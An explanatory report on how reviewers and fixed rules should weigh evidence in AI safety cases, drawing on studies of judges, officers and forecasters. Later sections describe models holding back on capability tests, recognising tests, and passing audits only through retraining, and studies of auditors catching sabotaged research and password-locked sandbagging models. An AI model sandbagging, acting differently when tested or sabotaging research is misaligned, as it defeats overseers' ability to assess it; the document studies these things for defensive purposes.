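*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a linear rule and a flexible one predict when the setting changes. The flexible rule can also learn curves, thresholds and combinations of cues, and it fits the old setting at least as well. But according to the paper's Proposition 1, the linear rule predicts better in the new setting if less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over.

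In an invented example, the outcome is how many hours a system withstands a red team. Half of all systems have an input filter and half have an output monitor, independently of each other. In the old setting, systems last 10 hours with neither safeguard, 30 with one and 90 with both. The flexible rule learns these figures exactly. The best linear rule adds 40 hours for each safeguard and is always off by 10 hours. The table shows what happens in two new settings.

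| Safeguards | Flexible rule's prediction | Linear rule's prediction | Actual hours if 30% of the pattern carries over | Actual hours if 80% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| One | 30 | 40 | 37 | 32 |
| Both | 90 | 80 | 83 | 88 |

If 30% of the pattern carries over, the flexible rule is always off by 7 hours and the linear rule by 3, so the linear rule is better, with a squared error of 9 compared with 49. If 80% carries over, the flexible rule is off by 2 hours and the linear rule by 8, so the flexible rule is much better, with a squared error of 4 compared with 64. If exactly half carries over, both are off by 5 hours.

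The general formula is:

error of the flexible rule − error of the linear rule = ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩

Here gₛ and gₜ are the nonlinear patterns in the old and new settings. The average square of the old pattern, ‖gₛ‖², is 100 in the example, and ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is the average product of the two patterns. When 30% carries over, the average product is 30 and the difference is 100 − 60 = 40, which matches 49 − 9. The difference is positive whenever the average product is less than half of ‖gₛ‖².

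This assumes that both rules learned their patterns without error. With limited data, a flexible rule usually learns its pattern less accurately, which raises the threshold. If learning errors added 40 more to the flexible rule's squared error than to the linear rule's, the linear rule would be more accurate whenever less than 70% of the pattern carried over. Lin and colleagues derive this result under what they call strong simplifying assumptions, and a well-designed flexible rule may not have the larger learning error.

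They also explain that a nonlinear pattern might fail to carry over because it may stand in for a factor nobody recorded. In a test of AI capabilities, that factor could be whether the model tried its best. A flexible rule might learn that a certain combination of scores indicates a model that held back. If the next generation of models holds back on different tests, that combination will no longer indicate holding back.

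The proposition is only a modest argument for linear rules in safety reviews. It compares one model with another, so it provides no evidence about whether either would beat an expert. It assumes that the mix of cases stays the same and scores predictions by their squared error, and Lin and colleagues say that rare but severe failures need a different analysis. Calculating how much of the pattern carries over to a new setting requires outcomes from that setting. The result also doesn't count against gates. A gate is nonlinear, but if a reviewer derives it from the structure of the argument rather than from past data, it remains valid for as long as the argument needs the sub-claim.

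The most important limitation is that the linear part must be the same in both settings. A linear rule has no protection if a linear relation changes.

### Five cues, one of which reverses

In the earlier example of five cues, each with a validity of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2 with the others, the equal-weight sum had a validity of 0.50. Suppose one cue's validity reverses to −0.3 while the correlations between cues stay the same. The validities then add up to 0.9 instead of 1.5, and the rule's validity falls in proportion, to 0.30.

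The meaning of a low number of reported incidents could reverse in this way. When all developers monitor their systems equally well, few reports are a good sign. But if some developers start monitoring far more carefully than others, the systems with the fewest reports may be the ones nobody is monitoring.

A rule that gave the reversed cue triple weight would do much worse, with its validity falling from 0.47 to 0.07. Equal weights therefore limit the damage from any single cue but don't prevent it. The table compares several ways of treating the suspect cue, with the other four weighted equally.

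| Treatment of the suspect cue | Validity if the cue still works | Validity if it has reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Triple weight | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Equal weight | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dropped | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Counted in the opposite direction | 0.37 | 0.62 |

A reviewer who notices the reversal and drops the cue keeps a validity of 0.47. Dropping the cue gives a higher expected validity if the chance that it has reversed is above about 13%, because dropping a good cue lowers validity by only 0.03, while keeping a reversed one lowers it by 0.17. Counting the cue in the opposite direction would be better still if the reviewer were right about the reversal, but that requires more confidence and some idea of how strong the new relation is.

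The reviewer also has to identify the right cue. A reviewer who senses a problem but drops a working cue instead of the reversed one gets a validity of 0.24, below the unchanged rule's 0.30. Even a reviewer who drops the right cue gains little if they then combine the other four mentally. If they were as inconsistent as the Illinois students who predicted grades, validity would fall from 0.47 to 0.31, barely above that of the unchanged rule. The best use of the reviewer's insight is therefore to correct the rule and keep using it.

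### Do experts notice?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition was often excellent.

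Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and identified the signs these nurses used. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults. A fixed rule built for adults would have counted those few in the wrong direction. The nurses interpreted them correctly because they had seen many sick infants and soon learned which ones had an infection.

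When feedback is misleading, experience can make intuition worse. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he suspected. Something similar could happen to AI auditors. If a developer retrains a model until it passes an audit, the auditors may conclude that their audit finds and removes bad behaviour, when the model has only learned to pass.

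Klein sees recognising that a case is unusual as a mark of real expertise. Good doctors sometimes realise that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. However, this ability depends on knowing what normal cases look like. Experts can be good at noticing oddities but, like everyone else, they cannot reliably tell their correct intuitions from their mistaken ones. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a cue has changed.

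This suggests trusting reviewers of AI safety cases more on some questions than on others. A red-teamer who breaks filters every week gets quick feedback and may well notice when a filter behaves strangely, but a reviewer who estimates the chance of a catastrophe gets almost no feedback. Kahneman and Klein consider such uneven skill normal. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Their paper presents what two experienced researchers agree on, not a new experiment, but it explains both good and bad expert performance.

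Laboratory studies have tested more directly whether people notice changing cues. *Learning in a changing environment* reports three experiments in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues as the relation between the cues and the outcome changed. They responded to both sudden and gradual changes, and had good insight into what they had learned. However, this kind of learning needs repeated feedback, which safety reviewers lack for severe harms.

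People also tend to misjudge how strongly to react to signs of change. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, describe earlier experiments in which people reacted too little when the system was unstable and the signals were precise, and too much when the system was stable and the signals were noisy. The proposed explanation, called system neglect, is that people focus on the signal and pay too little attention to how often the system changes. Suppose a surprising test result is five times as likely if a cue has changed its meaning as if it hasn't. The result should raise the probability of a change from 30% to 68% if such changes are common, but only from 2% to 9% if they are rare. A reviewer who said 40% in both cases would react too little in the first and too much in the second.

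A second research team found the same pattern in forecasts of a continuously changing series, but the explanation is open to question. A peer reviewer of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a brain-imaging study of the effect, pointed out that people would appear to show system neglect if they avoided extreme answers and reported figures closer to 50%. The remedy is similar either way. Safety case reviewers should write down how likely they think a change is before they see a surprising result.

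### Rules that adapt

Some fixed rules can adjust to changes that nobody has noticed. The best-known example concerns Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits related to flu. According to Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a linear rule. In a test on new data from 2007 and 2008, the rule's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

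Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which came in summer, when there had been little flu in the data used to build the rule. Google raised the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. One likely reason is that news reports led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, which made searches a weaker sign of illness. After two more updates, Google shut the service down in 2015.

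Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a recency rule, which uses only last week's share of flu-related visits as its prediction for this week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the recency rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The comparison somewhat favors the recency rule because it uses the final official figures, which the authorities revise after the week is over. With the figures first published, where available, the recency rule was still clearly more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

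Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute much of this to simplicity. Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that adaptability matters more. If the normal share of flu-related visits jumps from 2% to 5%, a rule built around the old average will be wrong by about 3 points every week until somebody updates it. The recency rule will make that error only once before catching up the next week. A complex model could be designed to adapt in the same way.

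A result from the original paper supports Castle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting each week from the same week of the previous year. That rule is just as simple, but it can't adapt within a season. Its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends.

Castle points out that the recency rule can't forecast exponential growth. If cases double every week, its prediction will always be half the true figure. In *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and his colleagues proposed a version that extrapolates the latest trend. In AI, capabilities tend to rise from one model to the next, so using the last model's score as the forecast for the new one will usually give too low a figure.

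A recency rule also needs frequent outcomes. It could work for the hours a filter survives or the number of blocked attacks per week. For catastrophes, it would predict every month that none will happen, because none happened the month before. Like Proposition 1, the flu study compares rules only with other rules, so it doesn't show whether an expert would have noticed the change in searches sooner.

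### Expiry dates, triggers and recalibration

A safety case can allow for change by stating how long its evidence remains valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask for this period and the reasons for it. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level. If a model stays under a threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay below the dangerous level.

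The reviewers' basic concern with this was that situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make a product more useful, so the company is working to develop abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. They recommended that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An expiry date alone isn't enough, because a single new model or tool can change the risk suddenly.

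Crude expiry dates can nevertheless work well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a rule that some companies use to predict whether past customers will buy again. It predicts that customers who bought something in the last nine months will return and that the rest won't. At an airline, the rule was wrong for 23% of customers, compared with 27% for a statistical model of buying behaviour. At a clothing company, the rule was wrong for 17% and the model for 25%, and at an online music shop the two methods tied. But the nine-month cutoff came from managers who had seen many customers leave or return, and nobody has comparable experience of how quickly AI evidence goes out of date.

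A reviewer can at least derive an expiry date from stated assumptions. In the five-cue example, it was worth dropping a cue once the chance that it had reversed exceeded about 13%. If a cue that still holds has a 5% chance of reversing each month, the chance that it has reversed is just under 10% after two months and about 14% after three. The cue should expire before the end of the third month unless somebody has checked it. An expired cue can be left out of an average until somebody checks it. If the expired evidence supports a gate, the gate should count as not met, because the argument needs that evidence.

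Between these dates, certain events should trigger a new review of the affected evidence. A safety case could include a list like this one.

| Event | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New groups of users, or new types of request | The mix of cases | Recalculate the averages, and test any type that is new |
| Signs that the model recognises tests | The link between test results and danger | Suspend the affected results until evidence of another kind supports them |
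| New tools, memory or permissions | The system | Repeat the capability and safeguard tests with the additions in place |
| A test reaches a real system | The assumption that tests are isolated | Stop testing, verify the isolation and re-examine earlier results |

The developer should write this list before deployment, when it has no particular event to explain away. Kahneman and Klein agree that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement and watch for relevant changes, but they note that operators become more passive once an algorithm is in charge. Fixed triggers also help with this problem, because checking for a trigger such as "any new tool" requires far less alertness than a general duty to look out for change.

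Recalibration means checking the rule against new outcomes and correcting it. Lin and colleagues recommend testing a rule on whole settings that weren't used to build it, such as a different hospital or a later period, because a random sample of the old data can't show whether the rule will work in new settings. For AI, this would mean building the rule without data from an entire generation of models or from any of one developer's systems. They also recommend finalizing the rules before anyone looks at the new outcomes. A developer could record its rule's prediction for the next round of red-teaming and then compare it with the result.

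A developer would need about 30 new cases to tell a cue with a validity of 0.3 from one that has reversed to −0.3, with a 5% chance of error either way. It could run that many red-team exercises in a reasonable time, but not that many major safety reviews, and catastrophes are rarer still. For severe harms, reviewers will therefore have to rely mostly on expiry dates and triggers.

Frequent reviews also need time that evaluators don't always get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model, but received four and narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If every trigger required a complete new review, developers would be tempted to ignore the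 triggers or rush the reviews. The structure of a safety case can limit this work because it shows which sub-claims depend on the changed evidence, and reviewers can start with those.

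## When does overriding a rule improve the decision?

A person overrides a rule when they depart from its verdict in one case without changing the rule. This helps when the person knows something important that the rule leaves out. Field studies suggest that people override rules much more often than they have such knowledge. If a cue's meaning has changed for all future cases, the remedy is to correct the rule instead of overriding it.

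### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl's best-known example, as Recht retells it, is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A table of past Fridays gives a 90% chance that he will go this week. But he has just broken his leg. Although the table may be right about Fridays in general, it doesn't record broken legs. A clinician who knows about the injury will put the chance near zero.

A broken leg is plainly decisive, even without statistics, because everyone understands how it keeps a man at home. A safety review can turn up similar facts. If the logs show that somebody had switched off a model's tools during its hacking tests, its low scores are weak evidence that it can't hack, whatever weight the rule gives them.

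Even so, Meehl wanted to "study the success frequency of the clinician's guesses" in the cases clinicians called different, and to ignore those guesses if the table did better. Suppose a clinician overrides the table on 20 Fridays, once because the professor has a broken leg and 19 times because he looks tired. If tiredness makes no difference, the professor will go to the cinema on about 17 of those 19 Fridays. The clinician's overrides are then right three times and wrong 17 times, so following the table on all 20 Fridays would have been more accurate.

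When there are only two possible verdicts, an override is right exactly when the rule is wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if the rule would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the rule is right 80% of the time, overrides chosen at random would be right 20% of the time. To reach 50%, the reviewer needs a warning sign that is four times as common when the rule is wrong as when it is right. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the sign must be nine times as common, so overriding a more accurate rule requires stronger evidence.

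### Overrides in hiring, bail and supervision

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a job test that 15 firms introduced for low-skilled service jobs. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that it increased the time new workers stayed by about 15%. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Those who did so more often made worse hires on average, even with similar pools of applicants. This result compares managers, not single decisions, so some of the exceptions may have been good ones. But it suggests that the habit of making exceptions led to worse hires overall.

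*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge may override the algorithm only because they want to release more or fewer people, which is not a forecasting error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released (the selective labels problem), so the researchers estimated this by extrapolating from judges who released most defendants with similar scores.

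The judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

The judges in that 10% had about as much experience as the others, and the clearest difference in their backgrounds was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were generally too imprecise to identify who belonged to this group. An AI safety reviewer may complete only a few major reviews a year, which is too few to check in this way whether that reviewer's overrides deserve trust.

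In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people under supervision in the US federal system, such as those on probation. Officers use a tool to place each person at one of four risk levels, and can then override the result. They overrode it for 10.6% of people, almost always to a higher level. The table covers only these 27,480 people.

| Risk level | New arrest within two years, by the tool's level | New arrest within two years, by the level after the override |
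|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low to moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The tool separated people well across the first three levels and placed only 33 people at the highest. After the overrides, the levels predicted arrests much less accurately, and the area under the curve fell from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Stricter supervision might itself prevent crime, which would make a justified override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues discount this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. But the two rates would be equal whether or not supervision prevented crime, because they count the same arrests among the same people.

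The overrides for sex offenders are better evidence on this point. Officers moved 93% of these people to the highest level, so nearly all were due the same supervision. Yet police arrested 6.5% of those the tool had rated low and 25% of those it had rated moderate. The tool's ratings still contained useful information, which the overrides discarded.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports more favourable results from parole in Georgia. It covers 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between supervision levels. Officers had overridden about a quarter of them. Harsher overrides reduced reoffending, and more lenient ones made no significant difference. The officers may have recognised who was dangerous, or closer supervision may have helped whoever received it. The same doubt would arise if a reviewer added monitoring to an AI system that then caused no harm, because nobody could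 tell whether the system would have been harmless without it.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

People can override a tool well when they have information it lacks. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff at its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system miscalculate some inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the corrected scores with what staff did, using data on 11,802 referrals.

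Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They couldn't see the correct scores, so they must have relied on the calls themselves or on the county's records. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems.

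Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those marked by mistake.

The staff could see correct data that the faulty tool lacked, so these results don't show that they would have beaten a tool that worked properly. They had also learned to do the job before the county introduced the scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. A safety case reviewer who sees only a summary score would not have the staff's access to other data.

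Extra information also seems to explain the differences between judges in the bail study. Good and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other facts. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's facts alone. Like most of the experts Dawes described, the weaker judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, but the good judges did better than theirs. In a survey, the good judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

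The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A reviewer who rejects an AI system because another developer's model caused an incident last week may be making the same mistake, unless the two systems share the flaw that led to the incident.

Requiring reasons doesn't seem to prevent bad overrides. The federal officers had to justify every discretionary override, and a supervisor had to approve it. Their most common reason, given in 25% of the overrides with a recorded reason, was substance abuse, which the tool already includes. An officer who raises the risk level for this reason may be counting the same fact twice. A stricter requirement would be to name a fact that the rule does not use and explain how it changes the risk.

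The evidence conflicts on whether large overrides are worse than small ones. Officers' discretionary overrides usually moved people by one level and lowered the area under the curve from 0.67 to 0.63, whereas the sex-offender overrides usually moved people to the highest level and lowered it from 0.66 to 0.51. But in a 2009 study of more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues found that large manual adjustments tended to improve the computer's forecasts, while small ones often made them worse.

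A likely explanation is that planners made large adjustments when they knew of a specific event, such as a promotion, and small ones out of habit. But the officers made their largest changes because an offender had a certain type of conviction, not because they had learned something new about that offender. The reason for a change therefore probably matters more than its size.

The direction of an override also affects whether it helps, but neither direction is always safe. In the supply-chain companies, upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, apparently because planners were too optimistic about sales. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and those overrides made prediction worse.

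The planners may also have done better because they soon learn how much their company sold. However, none of these studies isolates the effect of such feedback, and the good judges in the bail study had no more experience than the others.

### Combining people and AI

Experiments on people working with AI also show that adding a person doesn't reliably improve a decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were most promising where people alone outperformed AI alone, and in tasks that involved creating content.

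This comparison is demanding, because a combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The studies were also published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested systems much weaker than today's. But the pattern has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the technology. A person who is better than the AI at a task can often tell when its advice is wrong, while a person who is worse will often replace good advice with bad.

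Sometimes combining a rule with expert judgement makes no measurable difference. In a randomised trial, a pretrial tool left judges' error rates almost unchanged. The judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. For AI safety cases, nobody knows whether reviewers or rules are more accurate, so it is hard to predict whether combining them would help.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

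The calculations for Professor Glotz treated both kinds of error as equally bad. In a safety review, approving an unsafe system is usually much worse than refusing a safe one, and this changes both the threshold for approval and the standard an override must meet.

Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, A the cost of approving an unsafe system, and R the cost of refusing a safe one. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected cost of approval is then p × A, and the expected cost of refusal is (1 − p) × R. The reviewer should approve only if approval has the lower expected cost:

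p × A < (1 − p) × R

Solving for p gives:

p < R / (A + R)

In the earlier example, where wrongful approval was 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1 / (99 + 1), or 1%. At a ratio of 9 it would be 10%, and at 999 it would be 0.1%. This is the same calculation as Recht's formula for a forecaster's average score, with the harm from each error in place of the scores.

Evidence about the system can't determine the ratio. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the choice of such a threshold is normative, meaning it depends on values. The developer or regulator should therefore fix the ratio before anyone knows which systems it would block. A low threshold also requires precise probabilities. With a 1% threshold, the verdict depends on whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%, and reviewers may not be able to distinguish the two.

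The same costs determine how often an override has to be right to be worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer refuses 100 systems that the rule would have approved. If one is unsafe, the reviewer avoids a cost of 99 but adds a cost of 1 for each of the 99 safe systems, so the total cost is unchanged. These overrides are therefore worthwhile if more than 1% of them are right. If the reviewer instead approves 100 systems that the rule would have refused, one unsafe system cancels the benefit of approving the other 99, so these overrides are worthwhile only if more than 99% of them are right.

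### Overrides that can only refuse

This difference is the main argument for one-way overrides, which let a reviewer turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. Similarly, a gate can block an approval but can't turn a refusal into one.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. The rule wrongly approves five of these and wrongly refuses 95 of the 950 safe systems. An informed reviewer then refuses 46 of the systems the rule approved, three of which are unsafe. A careless reviewer instead refuses a random fifth of the approved systems. In the last row, the informed reviewer may also approve systems, and approves 41 that the rule had refused, of which 40 are safe.

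| Procedure | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Total cost at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 5 (10%) | 95 (10%) | 590 |
| Informed reviewer, may only refuse | 2 (4%) | 138 (14.5%) | 336 |
| Careless reviewer, may only refuse | 4 (8%) | 266 (28%) | 662 |
| Informed reviewer, may refuse or approve | 3 (6%) | 98 (10.3%) | 395 |

The informed reviewer's refusals lower the total cost considerably even though only 7% of them are right, whereas the reviewer's approvals raise it despite being right 98% of the time.

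One-way overrides can reduce wrongful approvals but risk more wrongful refusals, so their value depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. The informed reviewer stops three unsafe systems but also refuses 43 safe ones, which is worthwhile if a wrongful approval is more than about 14 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Being more cautious without having more information can make decisions worse even if a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad. Only 0.6% of the systems that the rule approves are unsafe, which is below the 1% threshold for refusal at that ratio, so refusing some of them at random does more harm than good.

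The federal officers' overrides were nearly all towards closer supervision, and they show how one-way overrides can go wrong. An officer may expect blame if someone at the low level commits a crime, but seldom for supervising a harmless person too closely. Someone reviewing an AI safety case could have the same incentive to be too cautious. If they rejected a safe system, the error would also stay hidden, because the system would never run and there would be no outcome to check.

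A limit on the number of overrides would make reviewers save them for their most serious doubts. Where strict safeguards make it acceptable, developers could also run limited trials of some refused systems to find out how often the refusals were mistaken. If the rule itself leads to a wrongful refusal, the developer can submit new evidence or argue for a correction to the rule that would apply to every developer.

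### Gaming the rule and pressing the reviewer

A developer that knows the rule can choose its evidence to suit it. Besides duplicating good tests or splitting up well-supported hazards, as in earlier examples, it can repeat a noisy test until the system passes. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each attempt, a developer that reports only the best of five independent attempts has a 41% chance of reporting a pass. The rule could require developers to disclose every attempt, but whoever writes it can't foresee every trick. A reviewer with the power to refuse approval can respond to a new trick, and the developer can't easily prepare for doubts it doesn't know about.

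Discretion leaves reviewers open to pressure. A reviewer may hesitate to delay a valuable launch, especially if they depend on the developer for access or future work. There is evidence from the courts that outside pressure can change discretionary decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. The election pressure favoured caution, whereas commercial pressure on a safety reviewer would usually favour approval.

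A rule can also change how much personal risk a decision-maker takes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Another version of the paper suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A safety reviewer who can point to the rule's approval may likewise have less reason to look for unusual facts that the rule doesn't account for.

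One-way overrides limit the damage from both gaming and pressure. The reviewer can still refuse a system if its developer games the rule, and a reviewer who gives in to the developer can't approve a system that the rule has refused. In the example of 1,000 systems, a reviewer who gave in completely would let through the five unsafe systems that the rule approves, but could let through all 50 unsafe systems if given the power to approve as well. The protection fails if a developer both produces evidence that satisfies the rule and persuades the reviewer not to object.

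## How could rules and reviewers be compared on AI safety cases?

To compare reviewers directly with a fixed rule, researchers would give both the same safety cases, record their verdicts, and wait to see which systems caused severe harm. This would take decades, and the results would still be hard to interpret. Researchers can instead use tasks with known answers, such as finding flaws planted in a safety case or problems trained into a model. Several recent auditing experiments use such tasks, but they compare auditors or tools with each other, not with a fixed rule for combining evidence.

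### Why outcomes can't settle the question

Suppose researchers somehow learned the truth about every system, and wanted to know whether a rule that is right 80% of the time really beats reviewers who are right 70% of the time. If each method judges its own set of cases, the number of cases each one needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 cases per method. At ten major reviews a year for each method, that would take 29 years. Fewer cases may be enough if both methods judge the same ones. For example, about 155 would be enough if the rule alone is right in 15% of cases and the reviewers alone are right in 5%.

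Severe harm is also too rare to be a useful criterion. If 30 approved systems cause no severe harm, the rate of severe harm could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, which is the p that solves (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05. A developer would need about 3,000 deployments without severe harm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, even if the deployments were all independent and alike.

The most informative cases are those where the rule and the reviewer disagree, because one of the two decisions must be wrong. But one of the decisions is also a refusal, so if the developer respects every refusal, none of these systems is deployed and there are no outcomes to show which decision was right.

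If the developer adds safeguards after a review, a harmless deployment doesn't show that the reviewer's warning was wrong. Researchers would need to know what the developer changed, and public records seldom show that. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, its researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. The companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but an outsider can't tell which.

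### Safety cases with planted flaws

Researchers could take sound safety cases, insert flaws into some of them, and compare how well fixed rules and expert reviewers detect the flaws. Because the researchers know which cases are flawed and where, they can count both missed flaws and false alarms.

The main difficulty is that a reviewer could be marked wrong for finding a real flaw in the original that nobody had noticed. *Tampered ML* (2026), which uses designs of published machine-learning experiments, has a useful check. People compare the original design with a flawed version, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

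The closest existing experiment uses research projects instead of safety cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten new AI safety experiments honestly. The researcher then repeated experiments with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion, which produced 12 sabotaged records. In 104 audits, 25 people judged whether a record was sabotaged and tried to explain how. For each audit, they had 90 minutes and the final report, code and logs, and they could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

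The area under the curve was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. The table shows how often they would have flagged a record at two levels of suspicion.

| Flag the record if suspicion is at least | Audits of sabotaged records flagged | Audits of honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% |
| 30% | 82% | 73% |

About half of the records in the experiment were sabotaged, and the auditors had been told to expect this. If only 1% of records were sabotaged, about 98% of the flags at the stricter level would be false alarms.

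The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of 155 opportunities and partly identified one in another 9%. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw, but none of the five noticed two other major flaws.

Pooling the audits' findings helped considerably. With half credit for partial answers, a single audit scored 22% on average, the best answers from two audits scored 34%, and the best from all the audits of a record scored 47%. A flaw that one auditor has correctly identified is real even if everyone else missed it, so a panel should collect its members' findings before it pools their probability estimates. But the combined scores assume that someone can tell the correct findings from the false ones, and 16 of the 33 flaws were not identified, even partly, in any audit.

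AI auditors did about as well as human auditors, or better. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and had an area under the curve of 0.73, though its lead over them could be due to chance.

These results come from a single saboteur, who already knew what the honest experiments had found. Shenoy and colleagues also think that auditors with more experience in AI safety research might do significantly better. Still, much of the evidence in a safety case is research like this. If reviewers can't tell whether a study is sound, both a rule and an expert will combine unreliable scores.

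### Models with a known hidden problem

Planted flaws test whether reviewers can judge an argument. Researchers can also test whether reviewers can judge a system by training a model to have a specific problem and asking auditors to find it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Each of these two did at least ten percentage points better on some test when given a password, which proved it had the hidden ability. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one underperforming model and flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

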